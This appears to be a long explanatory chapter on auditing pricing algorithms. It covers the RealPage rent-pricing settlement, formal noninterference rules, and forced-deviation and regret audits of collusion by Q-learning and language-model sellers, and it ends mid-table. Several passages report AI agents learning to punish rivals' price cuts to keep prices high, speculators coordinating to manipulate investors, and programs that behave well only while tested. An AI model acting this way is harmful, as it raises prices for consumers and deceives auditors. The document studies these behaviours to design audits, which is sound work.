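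## RealPage: a ban on pricing from rivals' private data

An investigator who wants to treat several accounts as one trader has to link the people behind them. Similarly, when sellers charge high prices together, US competition law requires proof that they agreed to do so. An agreement is difficult to prove if the sellers simply follow the same software. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued it in August 2024 and later settled for limits on the use of rivals' private data. An auditor can test such limits by running the software twice.

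### How the software set rents

The Department of Justice's amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), accuses RealPage and six large landlords. It describes two closely related programs, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar. RealPage settled without admitting the allegations.

Landlords who used these programs gave RealPage nightly data on each apartment, including the rent after discounts, lease status, and how many people had visited or applied. Public listings show asking rents for vacant apartments but nothing about renewals. The two programs priced about 3 million apartments, but RealPage had private data on more than 16 million, partly from landlords who used its other products.

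According to the complaint, rivals' private data affected rents at several steps.

| Step | What the software did with rivals' data |
|---|---|
| Training (AIRM only) | Learned from millions of leases how supply and demand behave |
| Market range | Calculated a minimum and maximum rent from leases at similar buildings nearby; never recommended less than the minimum, but could exceed the maximum |
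| Following the market | Recommended an increase when rivals' rents rose, even if the building was filling as expected |
| Size of the change | Estimated how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each rent |
| Lease length | Charged more for leases that would end when many other apartments became available |

The last step could only raise prices, and it applied even when the landlord rejected the recommended rent. A landlord who overrode every recommendation could therefore still charge rents that depended on rivals' private data. A RealPage executive told one landlord that such data could reveal days when "we may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase".

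### Why the government needed an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not forbid charging a high price or copying a rival's price. Two landlords may read each other's advertisements and both raise their rents without agreeing to. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit cannot proceed on claims of parallel conduct alone, without other facts that suggest an agreement. Any sensible seller takes account of rivals' public prices, and a court could hardly order sellers to ignore them.

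A monitor therefore can't detect the offense from prices alone, because two landlords who agreed to follow the software can leave the same joint trace as two who each decided independently to follow it.

The government alleged that landlords made two kinds of agreement: to share private data that RealPage would use to price rivals' apartments, and to use RealPage's software to align their rents. Each landlord's contract was with RealPage, but the complaint cites testimony and messages as evidence that landlords knew their competitors had made the same agreements.

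The Ninth Circuit took a narrower view of shared software in a case about Las Vegas hotels. Guests claimed that the hotels had inflated room rates by using software from Cendyn. They first alleged that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software's recommendations, but Mondaq reports that they dropped this claim on appeal. They then argued only that the hotels' separate software licenses had together raised prices. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Carlos Bea (2025) upheld the dismissal. The court explained that an agreement among the hotels to obey a third party's recommendations would clearly be illegal, but that independently buying the same software was not. In December 2025, the court refused to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*.

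The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the guests had alleged the use of the hotels' nonpublic data. That could describe a program that uses each hotel's private data to price only that hotel's rooms, or one that also uses it to price competitors' rooms, as RealPage's software allegedly did with apartments. A ban on pricing from rivals' private data would affect only the second program.

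Two states changed their laws in October 2025. California's AB 325 makes it illegal to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce anyone into adopting its recommendations. The law covers any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

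New York's law covers only rental housing. It forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects and processes data from two or more landlords, even if the data is public. Nobody has to prove separately that the landlords agreed to set rents together. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech.

### The settlement

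The Department of Justice and RealPage proposed their settlement on November 24, 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the settlement divides the software's operation into two phases. "Runtime operation" means producing a rent for a particular apartment or floor plan, and "model training" means building the models that help produce that rent.

| Phase | Other owners' private data | Further terms |
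|---|---|---|
| Runtime operation | Generally forbidden | Exceptions for some surveys from before September 30, 2024, and for buildings with too little history, which may borrow data from another metropolitan area |
| Model training | Allowed if at least 12 months old and not from an active lease | Rents may train only one model, which predicts renewals; current models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state |

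The software must also let recommended rents fall as far below the market range as they may rise above it, and RealPage may not pressure landlords to accept its recommendations. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

In May 2026, the government told the court that the deal fully resolved its concerns (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). The judge has since approved it. North Carolina is continuing its own case, according to WSOC-TV. Renters had sued separately in Tennessee, where a federal court in October 2026 approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

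### Two rent recommendations

With some exceptions, the runtime rule allows a recommendation to depend on the owner's private data and on public data, but not on rivals' private data. Suppose a program starts with a building's current rent and moves halfway toward the rents that rivals' tenants actually pay. An auditor runs it on two sets of inputs.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Building's current rent | $2,000 | $2,000 |
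| Building's vacant apartments | 4 | 4 |
| Rivals' advertised rent | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Rivals' actual rent after discounts (private) | $1,920 | $2,080 |
| **Recommended rent** | **$1,960** | **$2,040** |

The program breaks the rule because its recommendation changed when only the rivals' private data changed. Neither run alone is enough to show this. A program without access to that data might recommend $1,960 because four apartments are vacant, and another might recommend $2,040 because rivals advertise $2,100. As with the secret bit, the ban is therefore a hyperproperty that no trace property can express.

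The noninterference formula becomes:

∀π. ∀π′. G (own(π) = own(π′) and public(π) = public(π′)) → G (rent(π) = rent(π′))

This version has a serious loophole. Landlords usually advertise the recommended rent, which makes it public. The building in the example would advertise $1,960 in one run and $2,040 in the other, so the public data would differ the next day. The condition would then fail, and the program would satisfy the formula because of a difference it had caused.

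The stricter pattern from Finkbeiner's survey closes the loophole by requiring equal rents until the permitted inputs first differ:

∀π. ∀π′. (G same-rent) or (same-rent U different-inputs)

Here "same-rent" means that the two runs have the same recommended rent, and "different-inputs" means that their own or public data differ. In the example the rents differ on the first day while the permitted inputs are still equal, so the program violates the formula whatever happens later.

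To apply either formula, an auditor must decide whose data counts as "own". The American Antitrust Institute (2026) found the settlement unclear on this point. The judgment restricts data from owners other than the owner of a "Subject Property", defined as a property for which the software recommends prices. That could mean only the building the software is currently pricing, or every building of every customer. On the second reading, RealPage could keep using all its customers' private data to price each customer's apartments. The government's explanation clearly supports the first reading, since it refers to a property owner's own nonpublic data.

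The Institute also pointed out that the runtime ban doesn't cover data about rivals that landlords type in themselves. A landlord could ask competitors about their leasing plans and enter the answers, and the software could use them to price that landlord's apartments. The exchange might be illegal for other reasons, but the formula would permit this use of the answers if it counted them as the landlord's own data.

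A simpler rule would forbid the software from reading rivals' private data at all while it sets rents:

G not read-rival-data

A ban on reading the data is a trace property, and a monitor can check it from a log of the files that the software opens. The settlement forbids "using" the data, which could mean reading it or letting it affect the rent. A ban on reading is stricter in one respect, because it also covers a program that reads the data for a statistical report without letting it affect a price. But the monitor will miss the data if someone puts it in a mislabeled file, which is a good reason to test the recommendations as well.

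### Replaying the software

An auditor could test the runtime rule in four steps.

1. Save a copy of the software, its trained models and all the inputs for one night.
2. Run it and record the recommended rents.
3. Replace the rivals' private data with different values, leave everything else alone, and run it again.
4. Compare the two sets of rents.

The auditor's comparison ends when the software produces its recommendation, before anyone in the market has seen it. The auditor therefore doesn't need a model of how everyone else would react, unlike an investigator in the Jane Street case.

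A difference between the runs proves a breach of the formula, provided the auditor has kept everything else the same. If the rents match, the software has passed only for the values tried, and a rule such as the market minimum may not have been triggered. Suppose the software would recommend $2,000 without any data from rivals. Raising the rivals' minimum from $1,800 to $1,900 changes nothing, but raising it to $2,050 pushes the recommendation up. An auditor should therefore read the code first and choose values that trigger each of its rules.

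The judgment lets the monitor inspect the code and obtain documents on how the software sets rents. It doesn't specifically mention running the software on altered data, though the monitor's general power to take necessary steps may well cover that. Landlords also have a reason to want such tests. Greystar, one of the six landlords, must accept a monitor under its settlement with the Department of Justice (2025) if it uses pricing software that hasn't been certified as meeting the limits both at runtime and in training.

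### Randomness, old data and public data

Some software recommends different rents on identical inputs because it makes random choices. The auditor can often save the random numbers and reuse them in the second run. If the rents always match, the rivals' data had no effect in those tests, but a mismatch no longer proves a leak. Suppose a program tosses a coin and adds $10 on heads when rivals' rents are low, but on tails when they are high. With the same toss, the program recommends different rents in the two cases. But the chance of the extra $10 is one-half in both, so the recommendation reveals nothing about the rivals.

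A fairer rule for such a program would require each rent to be equally likely in both cases. Probabilistic hyperlogics can express rules of this kind. To check compliance, the auditor has to compare frequencies over many runs. If a program recommends the higher of two rents 50 percent of the time with one set of rivals' data and 60 percent with another, an auditor who runs it about 400 times on each set would detect the difference four times out of five.

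The replay can also miss rivals' data that was used to train the model. Suppose a model learned from private leases that tenants in one neighborhood will tolerate an 8 percent increase. Replacing tonight's data does not remove that knowledge, so the software can pass the replay and still use it to set rents. To catch this, the auditor has to change the training data, retrain the model and compare the resulting rents.

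The settlement permits training on old data. A complete ban on influence through training would rule out nearly any model that learns from several landlords' leases, since each lease may shift the model slightly. An auditor can treat the permitted leases as public inputs, change only the newer ones, and check that the retrained model stays the same. The auditor must inspect the model separately for the limit on geography, because that limit restricts what the model may learn from permitted data.

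Old leases can also remain informative. Someone who knows the actual rents from 16 months ago and how advertised rents have moved since can estimate today's actual rents fairly well.

Public data can reveal private data more directly. The formula compares only runs with the same public data, so the software may use whatever it can infer from advertisements. If every landlord advertised the rents that tenants actually paid, any two runs with the same public data would also have the same rents, and the formula would place no limit on how the software used them.

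How "public" is defined therefore matters a great deal. The RealPage judgment treats asking rents and discounts as public if a landlord would disclose them to anyone who plausibly poses as a renter. The Department of Justice's (2026) proposed settlement with another landlord, Willow Bridge, adds that a subscription fee alone does not make information private. New York's law avoids much of this difficulty by covering public data as well, but it also restricts software that does little more than read competitors' advertisements.

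### Would the rule lower rents?

An auditor can prove a breach of this ban without establishing what the price should have been, which the CFTC had to do in the Wilson case. Because the ban does not depend on that price, complying with it does not guarantee competitive rents.

The American Antitrust Institute describes how RealPage could raise rents without private data. It could recommend an arbitrary 20 percent increase to every customer in a city. Each landlord, expecting competitors to receive similar advice, could then safely raise rents by 10 percent. The software would still pass every replay because it used no private data. Pricing algorithms can also learn to keep prices high without sharing any data.

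The rule can also forbid a rent cut. In Run 1 of the example, the program recommended $1,960 because its data included rivals' secret discounts. Without that data, the landlord might have kept the rent at $2,000. A program that always undercut its rivals' actual rents by $20 would break the rule every night while pushing rents down.

The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied how pricing software such as RealPage's affected rents in US apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with the software raised rents more than others in good times and cut them more in bad times, as one would expect if it helped landlords respond to demand. But rents were also higher where more landlords used the software, and the data fitted a model of coordination better than one in which each landlord maximized its own profit. They estimated that coordination raised rents by about $25 per apartment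 per month. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such software cost tenants in buildings that used it $70 a month.

RealPage disagrees, and its lawyer told ProPublica that its use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies, and more procompetitive effects". The rent cuts in bad times give this some support, though they don't rule out coordination at other times. Prosecutors cite a landlord who raised rents by more than 25 percent within 11 months of adopting the software, but that is weak evidence without a comparison to similar buildings nearby. The two economic estimates are more useful, but both depend on a model of what landlords would have charged if they had priced independently.

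Those estimates also don't separate the effect of sharing data from the effect of following the same pricing rules. If most of the effect came from the common rules, rents could stay high after RealPage stops using rivals' data. The Institute asked the government to keep monitoring rents and to reopen the case if they remain above the competitive level. Under the judgment, the government has five years to seek further measures if the existing ones fail. To use rents as evidence of that failure, it would need an estimate of the competitive level.

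## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high: outcome measures and forced deviations

Economists who simulate a market can calculate the competitive price exactly because they choose the sellers' costs and the customers' behavior, whereas a government has to estimate competitive rents. In these simulations, pricing programs often learn to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging data or messages. But a high price can have several causes, and a record of prices may not show whether a seller would suffer for cutting its price.

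### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment, in which two programs sold similar products in a simulated market. Both programs used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Byrd's simulated spoofer also used. In each round, they each chose one of 15 prices at the same time, knowing only the two prices from the round before. Each program's strategy is therefore a table that lists one price for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices.

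The programs began by choosing at random and experimented less and less as they learned. After charging price a in situation s, a program updated its estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run profit from doing so:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ, the weight on the next round's profits, was 0.95. Because the estimate includes the profits expected in the next situation, a program can learn that a price cut today lowers profits tomorrow.

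A standard formula determined each seller's share of the customers. If the two sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one's share is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / (e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1)

The 1 stands for customers who buy from neither seller. Customers switch more readily to the cheaper seller when μ is small. Calvano and colleagues set μ to 0.25 and each seller's cost per unit to 1.

In this market the competitive price is 1.47. This is the Nash price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone in a single round. The monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' combined profit, is 1.93. Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' success with a profit index:

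index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. It was 0.85 in the main experiment and between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

### How the index depends on costs and demand

An outside auditor would have to estimate the costs and the demand formula, which Calvano and colleagues chose themselves. Suppose an auditor finds that both sellers charge 1.80 and tries four sets of assumptions.

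| Assumed cost | Assumed μ | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Profit index at 1.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.91 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.69 | 2.00 | 0.55 |
| 1.38 | 0.25 | 1.80 | 2.05 | about 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 2.19 | about 0 |

The same price could be close to the monopoly price or perfectly competitive. Sales figures would help the auditor identify the last row, where each seller serves 37 percent of customers instead of 41 percent. The first three rows all imply the same sales, so the auditor needs the sellers' cost records to tell them apart.

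Given the costs and the demand formula, a limit on the index, such as G (index ≤ 0.5), is an ordinary trace property of the joint trace. As in the Wilson case, the hard part is choosing the baseline.

### Forcing a price cut

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a system of rewards and punishments. If a cartel member undercuts its rivals, they punish it severely enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Even an index based on the right costs doesn't show that the sellers are colluding in this sense.

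For example, suppose both sellers in Calvano's market charge 1.80 and earn 0.327 each per round. A seller that cuts its price to 1.61 earns 0.364 in that round, a gain of 0.037. If the other seller never reacts, the first can collect this gain every round. But if the cut leads to a single round in which both charge 1.55, each earns 0.254, and the seller that made the cut loses 0.073, about twice what it gained.

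Calvano and colleagues used a forced deviation to find out which of these would happen. They waited until the programs had settled on their strategies, made one of them cut its price for one round, and then let both go back to following their learned strategies.

The other program usually cut its price too, and prices then climbed back over five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, for instance, the other program dropped to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. More than 95 percent of the forced cuts were unprofitable. On average, a forced cut lowered the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent.

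After a small forced price cut, both programs charged even less than the cut price before raising their prices again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be odd in a system that was merely returning to its resting point.

They also tested programs that could not collude in this way. Programs without a memory can't punish anyone, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. When the weight on future profits fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16. Up to 0.12 of that 0.16 could arise because the 15 available prices did not include the exact competitive price.

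### Collusion or a side effect of learning?

Other economists suspected that many of the high prices came from how the programs learn. In 2022, John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared two kinds of program that gave no weight to future profits, so the threat of punishment could not have kept either from cutting its price. The first kind updated its estimate only for the price it had just charged, and it could end up close to the monopoly price. The second kind also calculated what its other prices would have earned, and it priced competitively.

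Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov argued in 2024 that some programs seem to collude only because they experiment too little, and that more thorough experimentation makes them more competitive. Calvano and his co-authors had already accepted part of this criticism in a 2023 article. They distinguished genuine collusion from "spurious" collusion, which can arise even where genuine collusion is impossible, and examined how the amount and type of experimentation affect which kind appears.

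A forced price cut helps to separate the two, but Epivent and Lambin found that Q-learning programs also start price wars when a rival *raises* its price. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) confirmed this with simulations in which the other seller's price fell by 1.27 for each unit of a forced cut and by 1.26 for each unit of a forced rise.

A seller has no obvious reason to punish a rival for raising its price and losing customers. The programs therefore seem to have learned to react to any departure from the usual prices, rather than to recognize cheating. But the reaction still makes price cuts unprofitable, which matters more than how it arose to a buyer who wants to know whether competition will lower the price.

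The strongest practical objection is that Q-learning programs learn to collude too slowly for it to matter to a firm, as den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel conclude in *Artificial Collusion* (2026). They were blunter in the abstract of their 2022 draft, where they saw "no immediate reason for alarm". At typical settings, Calvano's programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle. That would take more than a year and a half for a shop that changed its prices once a minute, and over 2,300 years for one that changed them daily. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that the time scale was an open issue, but noted that prices begin to rise much earlier.

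A firm could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulation first. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied pretrained programs that meet unfamiliar rivals and have limited time to adapt. When the sellers had equal costs, firms that chose rationally among such programs could still end up with collusive prices. Among Q-learning programs, shorter games made collusion less likely, and unequal costs greatly reduced it. Calvano and colleagues, who gave both sellers the same learning settings, found an index of 0.76 even when one seller's costs were half the other's.

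Luo and colleagues also found no credible threats among their pretrained pairs. A threat is credible if the seller would still find the punishment worth carrying out when the time came. The results suggest that high prices may survive without the enforcement that economic theory emphasizes, which makes it more important to measure prices and responses separately.

Evidence from real markets mostly concerns prices and margins. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose where both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing algorithms. That is a reason for concern, but we can't tell from margins alone how either station would have responded to a price cut.

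### Traders that hold back

In a 2025 working paper, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji asked the same question about financial trading. Their Q-learning traders know an asset's true value and trade alongside others who buy and sell at random. A dealer who sees only the total of all orders sets the price. Large orders reveal what the informed traders know and move the price against them, so they earn more in total if they all place smaller orders.

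Tran and Yu describe two mechanisms behind the high profits in this work. When there is little random trading, the traders can detect a rival's aggressive orders and respond to them. When there is a lot, they avoid placing aggressive orders because of a bias in how they learn. Such an order sometimes loses money by bad luck, and a trader that gives up on aggressive orders as a result seldom tries them again, so it doesn't correct the mistake.

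Tran and Yu's own simulations strongly support the second mechanism. With plenty of random trading, two Q-learning traders moved 86 percent of the way from competitive trading to what a cartel would choose. When one was forced to trade more aggressively, it gained, and the other did not react. Traders that ignored the future held back even more than a cartel would. Such a trader still traded about a third too little when it had no rival to collude with.

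Their evidence for the first mechanism is weaker. When there was little random trading, the other trader responded to aggression, but not enough to make it unprofitable. That market therefore also had no cartel enforcement as defined above.

Dou and Goldstein have since studied AI agents that plan ahead. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. These speculators would move the price on purpose instead of holding back. An investigator would still need to find out how the others would respond if one sold early.

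### An audit with copied markets

Tran and Yu turned the forced price cut into a general audit for agents built on language models. These agents are harder to test than Calvano's programs because they choose their words, and therefore their prices, partly at random, so two runs of the same market can differ even if nobody intervenes. The audit deals with this randomness in four steps.

1. Save the state of a running market, including each agent's price history and notes.
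2. Make a copy in which one agent cuts its price for a single round, either by 10 percent or to whatever price would earn it most in that round.
3. Let the original and the copy continue with the same random seeds, the numbers that determine an agent's random choices.
4. Compare the other agent's prices and the first agent's profits in the two versions.

Because the seeds are the same, any later difference should come from the forced cut. Tran and Yu checked this by copying markets without forcing a cut. Agents run on Tran and Yu's servers gave identical answers in 94 to 98 percent of cases. Agents run through OpenAI's online interface, which does not guarantee that a seed will reproduce an answer, did so in only 23 to 45 percent. The mismatches made the results noisier but did not bias them in either direction.

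The auditor can use the copy to carry out the counterfactual run, so it doesn't need a separate model of the other seller's reactions. SEBI cannot do this in the Jane Street case because it cannot rerun January 17, 2024, with the same 1.6 million options traders.

Sellers that aren't colluding also react to price cuts. In Calvano's market, if a rival's price falls from 2.00 to 1.80, the price that maximizes a seller's profit in that round falls from 1.687 to 1.614, which is 0.37 for each unit of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu use this as a baseline and call a response punishment only if it is larger.

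This baseline is less sensitive to assumptions than the profit index. Let s be the seller's share of customers at its best price and r the rival's share. If the rival cuts its price slightly, a profit-maximizing seller lowers its own price by s × r / (1 − s) times the rival's cut. This fraction is always below 1 because r is less than 1 − s. A seller that matches the cut in full therefore reacts more strongly than a profit-maximizer would, whatever its costs, as long as the demand formula has the right form.

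The audit includes placebo agents that cannot collude, such as those told to consider only the current round. If their prices or apparent responses also look collusive, those signs are weak evidence of collusion. Earlier researchers had looked for punishment by checking whether a seller's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found that a language model told to ignore the future also showed this pattern, about twice as strongly as GPT-4 had in the original study.

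They also multiplied every price and cost by 10, as if the market had switched to another currency. A strategy that responds properly to the market should keep the same index. In one test, agents that had trained against copies of themselves had learned to add a fixed 0.50 to their cost, which is near the competitive markup of 0.47. They still added 0.50 in the new currency, where the competitive markup was 4.73, and their price index (the same measure calculated from prices) fell from 0.06 to −0.94.

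The trading market offers a more extreme case. Two copies of the language model Qwen3-8B barely changed their orders between a market with little random trading and one with a lot. Yet their index was −5.10 in the first, which made them seem fiercely competitive, and 1.37 in the second, which made them seem more restrained than a cartel.

An audit that never finds punishment might be unable to detect it, so Tran and Yu included positive controls, agents they knew would punish. Qwen3-8B sellers told to answer any undercutting with a round at the competitive price cut their prices by 1.72 per unit, and the audit detected it. Q-learning sellers like Calvano's cut theirs by 1.30 per unit, and the forced cut lost money.

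### Same prices, different responses

The audit's main result comes from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Tran and Yu trained it by rewarding profitable choices, with separate versions trained against two scripted rivals.

One rival always charged whatever the model had charged in the previous round. A price cut won the model extra customers for only one round before this rival matched it, so the model learned to keep its price high. The other rival charged the monopoly price in about half of the rounds and undercut it by 10 to 25 percent in the rest. A costly price war would have stopped the undercutting for ten rounds, but the model never learned to start one. Instead, it learned to match the rival's previous price.

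Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. "Deterred" agents had trained against the first rival and "matching" agents against the second. The table shows the first pair of each kind, with gains in units of one round's competitive profit.

| | Deterred agents | Matching agents |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price (cost = 1.00) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Profit relative to competitive profit | 1.50 | 1.49 |
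| Response to a 10% cut, per unit | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain from the cut over nine rounds | +0.39 | −0.18 |

Both pairs charge twice their cost and earn almost the same profits. But a deterred agent could profit by undercutting its copy, because neither has learned to retaliate, whereas a matching agent that makes the same cut loses money. The deterred agents keep their prices high because they still follow a policy that made sense only against the rival they trained with.

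The audit can also identify which seller is responsible. In a mixed pair, the deterred agent lost 0.49 by cutting its price because the matching agent followed. The matching agent gained 0.40 from the same cut because the deterred agent ignored it.

When Tran and Yu repeated the matching agents' training with nine random seeds, the results were inconsistent. The copies kept their prices near 2.00 in seven runs and pushed each other's prices down toward cost or below in the other two. In four of the seven, a 10 percent price cut lost money, though only narrowly in two of them. With so few seeds, the true share of runs that would produce cartel-enforcing agents could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent. By contrast, a cut was profitable against all three versions of the deterred agent.

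The enforcement was so weak because a price cut loses only slightly more in the second round than it gains in the first. An agent that cuts its price by 10 percent from 2.00 gains 0.395 in the first round. In the next round it returns to 2.00 while its copy charges 1.80, and it loses 0.434. If both agents keep copying each other, they alternate indefinitely. With future profits discounted by 5 percent per round, the cut gains 0.20 over nine rounds but loses 0.18 if the alternation never ends. In such a case, the verdict depends on how long the auditor watches. The first pair in the table lost money even within nine rounds because both of its agents tended to stay at the lower price.

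Whether a price cut is profitable also depends on its size. The agents charge slightly more than the monopoly price, so a small reduction raises their combined profit. Cuts of up to 5 percent were generally profitable even when the other agent matched them, while cuts of 20 percent lost money. A patient seller could therefore lower its price in small steps.

### GPT-5.2 and other untrained sellers

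Tran and Yu also audited language models that had received instructions but no special training in pricing. Of nine such sellers, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10 percent cut almost exactly, lowering its price by 1.01 units for each unit of the cut, compared with 0.37 for a seller that maximizes each round's profit.

Yet GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. An auditor who looked only at average profit might have cleared the model. Punishment and high prices can therefore each occur without the other, and an auditor has to measure both.

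Tran and Yu reopened one of the two cartel-like sessions and changed one sentence in the instructions so that only the current round's profit counted. The model still had the same price history and the same written plan, which included matching price cuts. Its average response fell from 0.99 to 0.40, about what a profit-maximizer would do. This is good evidence that the matching served a long-term purpose, although it comes from only four forced cuts in one session.

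In these tests, the price cut lost about as much money against the short-sighted version as against the original. The agent that made the cut also changed its later prices, which affected its profits. Tran and Yu therefore judged GPT-5.2 by the size of its response.

### What a forced cut can miss

The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, and their training lasted about 100,000 rounds. Larger models or longer training might produce stronger enforcement. The newest model Tran and Yu tested as a seller was GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

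A test with a one-round price cut will also miss an agent that tolerates a single low price but punishes a rival that keeps undercutting. Calvano and colleagues tried five-round cuts and saw a similar pattern, but an auditor can't assume that other agents will respond the same way.

An agent may also punish price cuts in some situations and not in others. When Tran and Yu added price wars to the model's training, it learned to start them, but often only in situations like those it had practiced. Copies of one version started a price war in response to a 20 percent cut in round 3, but only followed the same cut in round 51. The model could see the round number in its instructions, and it had trained for only 16 rounds at a time. An auditor who tested this agent only late in a session would have missed its most severe punishment.

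The audit also requires a market that the auditor can copy. Tran and Yu suggest testing a deployed agent in a replica of its market, or comparing forced price cuts across similar real markets. A replica has to include a model of demand, so the auditor again relies on estimates to decide whether a price cut would be profitable. Measuring the agent's response is easier, because an auditor with access to the program can give it two price histories that differ only in the rival's last price, much as one could rerun RealPage's software with altered data.

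A positive result would not settle a legal case, because US law would still require proof of an agreement. A shop that promises to match any lower price would also respond in full to every cut.

### Why the market's own traces are not enough

The deterred and matching agents show a limit on monitoring that applies even if the monitor can see every run. In idealized form, the deterred agent always charges 2.00, and the matching agent starts at 2.00 and then charges whatever its rival charged last.

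A market with two deterred agents has exactly one trace, in which both sellers charge 2.00 forever. A market with two matching agents has the same single trace, so the two markets have the same trace set T. Since a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable trace sets, it must accept both markets or neither. Therefore, no trace property or hyperproperty of the market can express the requirement that nobody enforces a cartel.

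This limit is stricter than the one in the secret-bit example, where comparing two runs of the program was enough. Collecting more runs doesn't help here, because the informative run begins with a price cut, which neither seller ever makes.

Tran and Yu's agents came close to this ideal. All 8,000 recorded prices from the first pair of deterred agents were exactly 2.00. The matching agents occasionally deviated. In one session, an agent charged only its cost in round 99 for no apparent reason, and its copy did the same in round 100. An auditor could learn something from such an accidental deviation, but can't count on one.

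One solution is to intervene, either in a model, with Finkbeiner and Siber's switches, which override a variable's usual equation, or in a running market, with a forced deviation. Both methods add runs with a price cut to the set of traces, so the two markets no longer look the same.

The other solution is to specify each agent separately, over every input it could receive. Its traces then include rival prices that never occur in the actual market. For an agent that remembers one round, a limit on retaliation could be:

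∀π. ∀π′. G (last-own(π) = last-own(π′) → |price(π) − price(π′)| ≤ 0.44 × |last-rival(π) − last-rival(π′)|)

"Last-own" and "last-rival" are the two prices from the previous round. The formula requires that if two runs differ only in the rival's last price, the agent's own prices differ by at most 0.44 times as much. That figure is the largest response Tran and Yu calculated for a seller that maximizes each round's profit. The deterred agent satisfies the formula, and the matching agent violates it. If the quantifiers ranged only over the market's own traces, both agents would satisfy it, because the rival's price would never vary.

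Sivachandran and Paleja take a similar approach. They say that an agent has a punishment strategy if its choice of prices depends on whether its rival has just defected. They measure this dependence by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each price in the two cases. They substantially reduced collusion among Q-learning sellers by subtracting a penalty for this dependence from the agent's reward during training.

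Their measure ignores the size of the response. For an agent that doesn't randomize, the distance is 1 whenever the two prices differ. A seller that sensibly lowers its price from 1.687 to 1.614 therefore gets the same score as one that starts a price war. The formula above separates these cases, but only because someone supplied the baseline of 0.44.

An auditor can check such a rule completely for one of Calvano's programs by reading the 225 rows of the program's table. A language model's possible inputs are practically unlimited, and some that look irrelevant can change its behavior. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the instructions, most of the trained Qwen3-0.6B agents started at exactly that price, although none had done so before. An auditor can write a rule that covers every input to such an agent, but can test the agent on only a sample of them.

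## Auditing a seller by its regret

An auditor can examine the prices a seller charged in its real market instead of testing the seller's program on artificial inputs. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that uses only the seller's own records, so it needs neither source code nor a copy of the market. They doubt that laboratory tests would be enough, because a program could behave well only while being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

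Under this audit, a seller counts as non-collusive if it charges roughly the most profitable price given what its rivals charge. Calibrated regret measures how far a seller falls short of this, as the extra profit it would have made by replacing each price it used with the best alternative for the rounds in which it used that price, with its rivals' prices unchanged.

### Six rounds with two prices

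Suppose a shop and its only rival each charge either $8 or $10 for an item that costs the shop $4. Ten customers arrive in each round. The shop sells 5 items if the two prices are equal, 9 if its price is lower and 1 if its price is higher.

| Round | Shop's price | Rival's price | Shop's profit | Profit at its other price | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $30 | $36 | +$6 |
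| 2 | $10 | $10 | $30 | $36 | +$6 |
| 3 | $8 | $8 | $20 | $6 | −$14 |
| 4 | $10 | $10 | $30 | $36 | +$6 |
| 5 | $10 | $8 | $6 | $20 | +$14 |
| 6 | $8 | $10 | $36 | $30 | −$6 |

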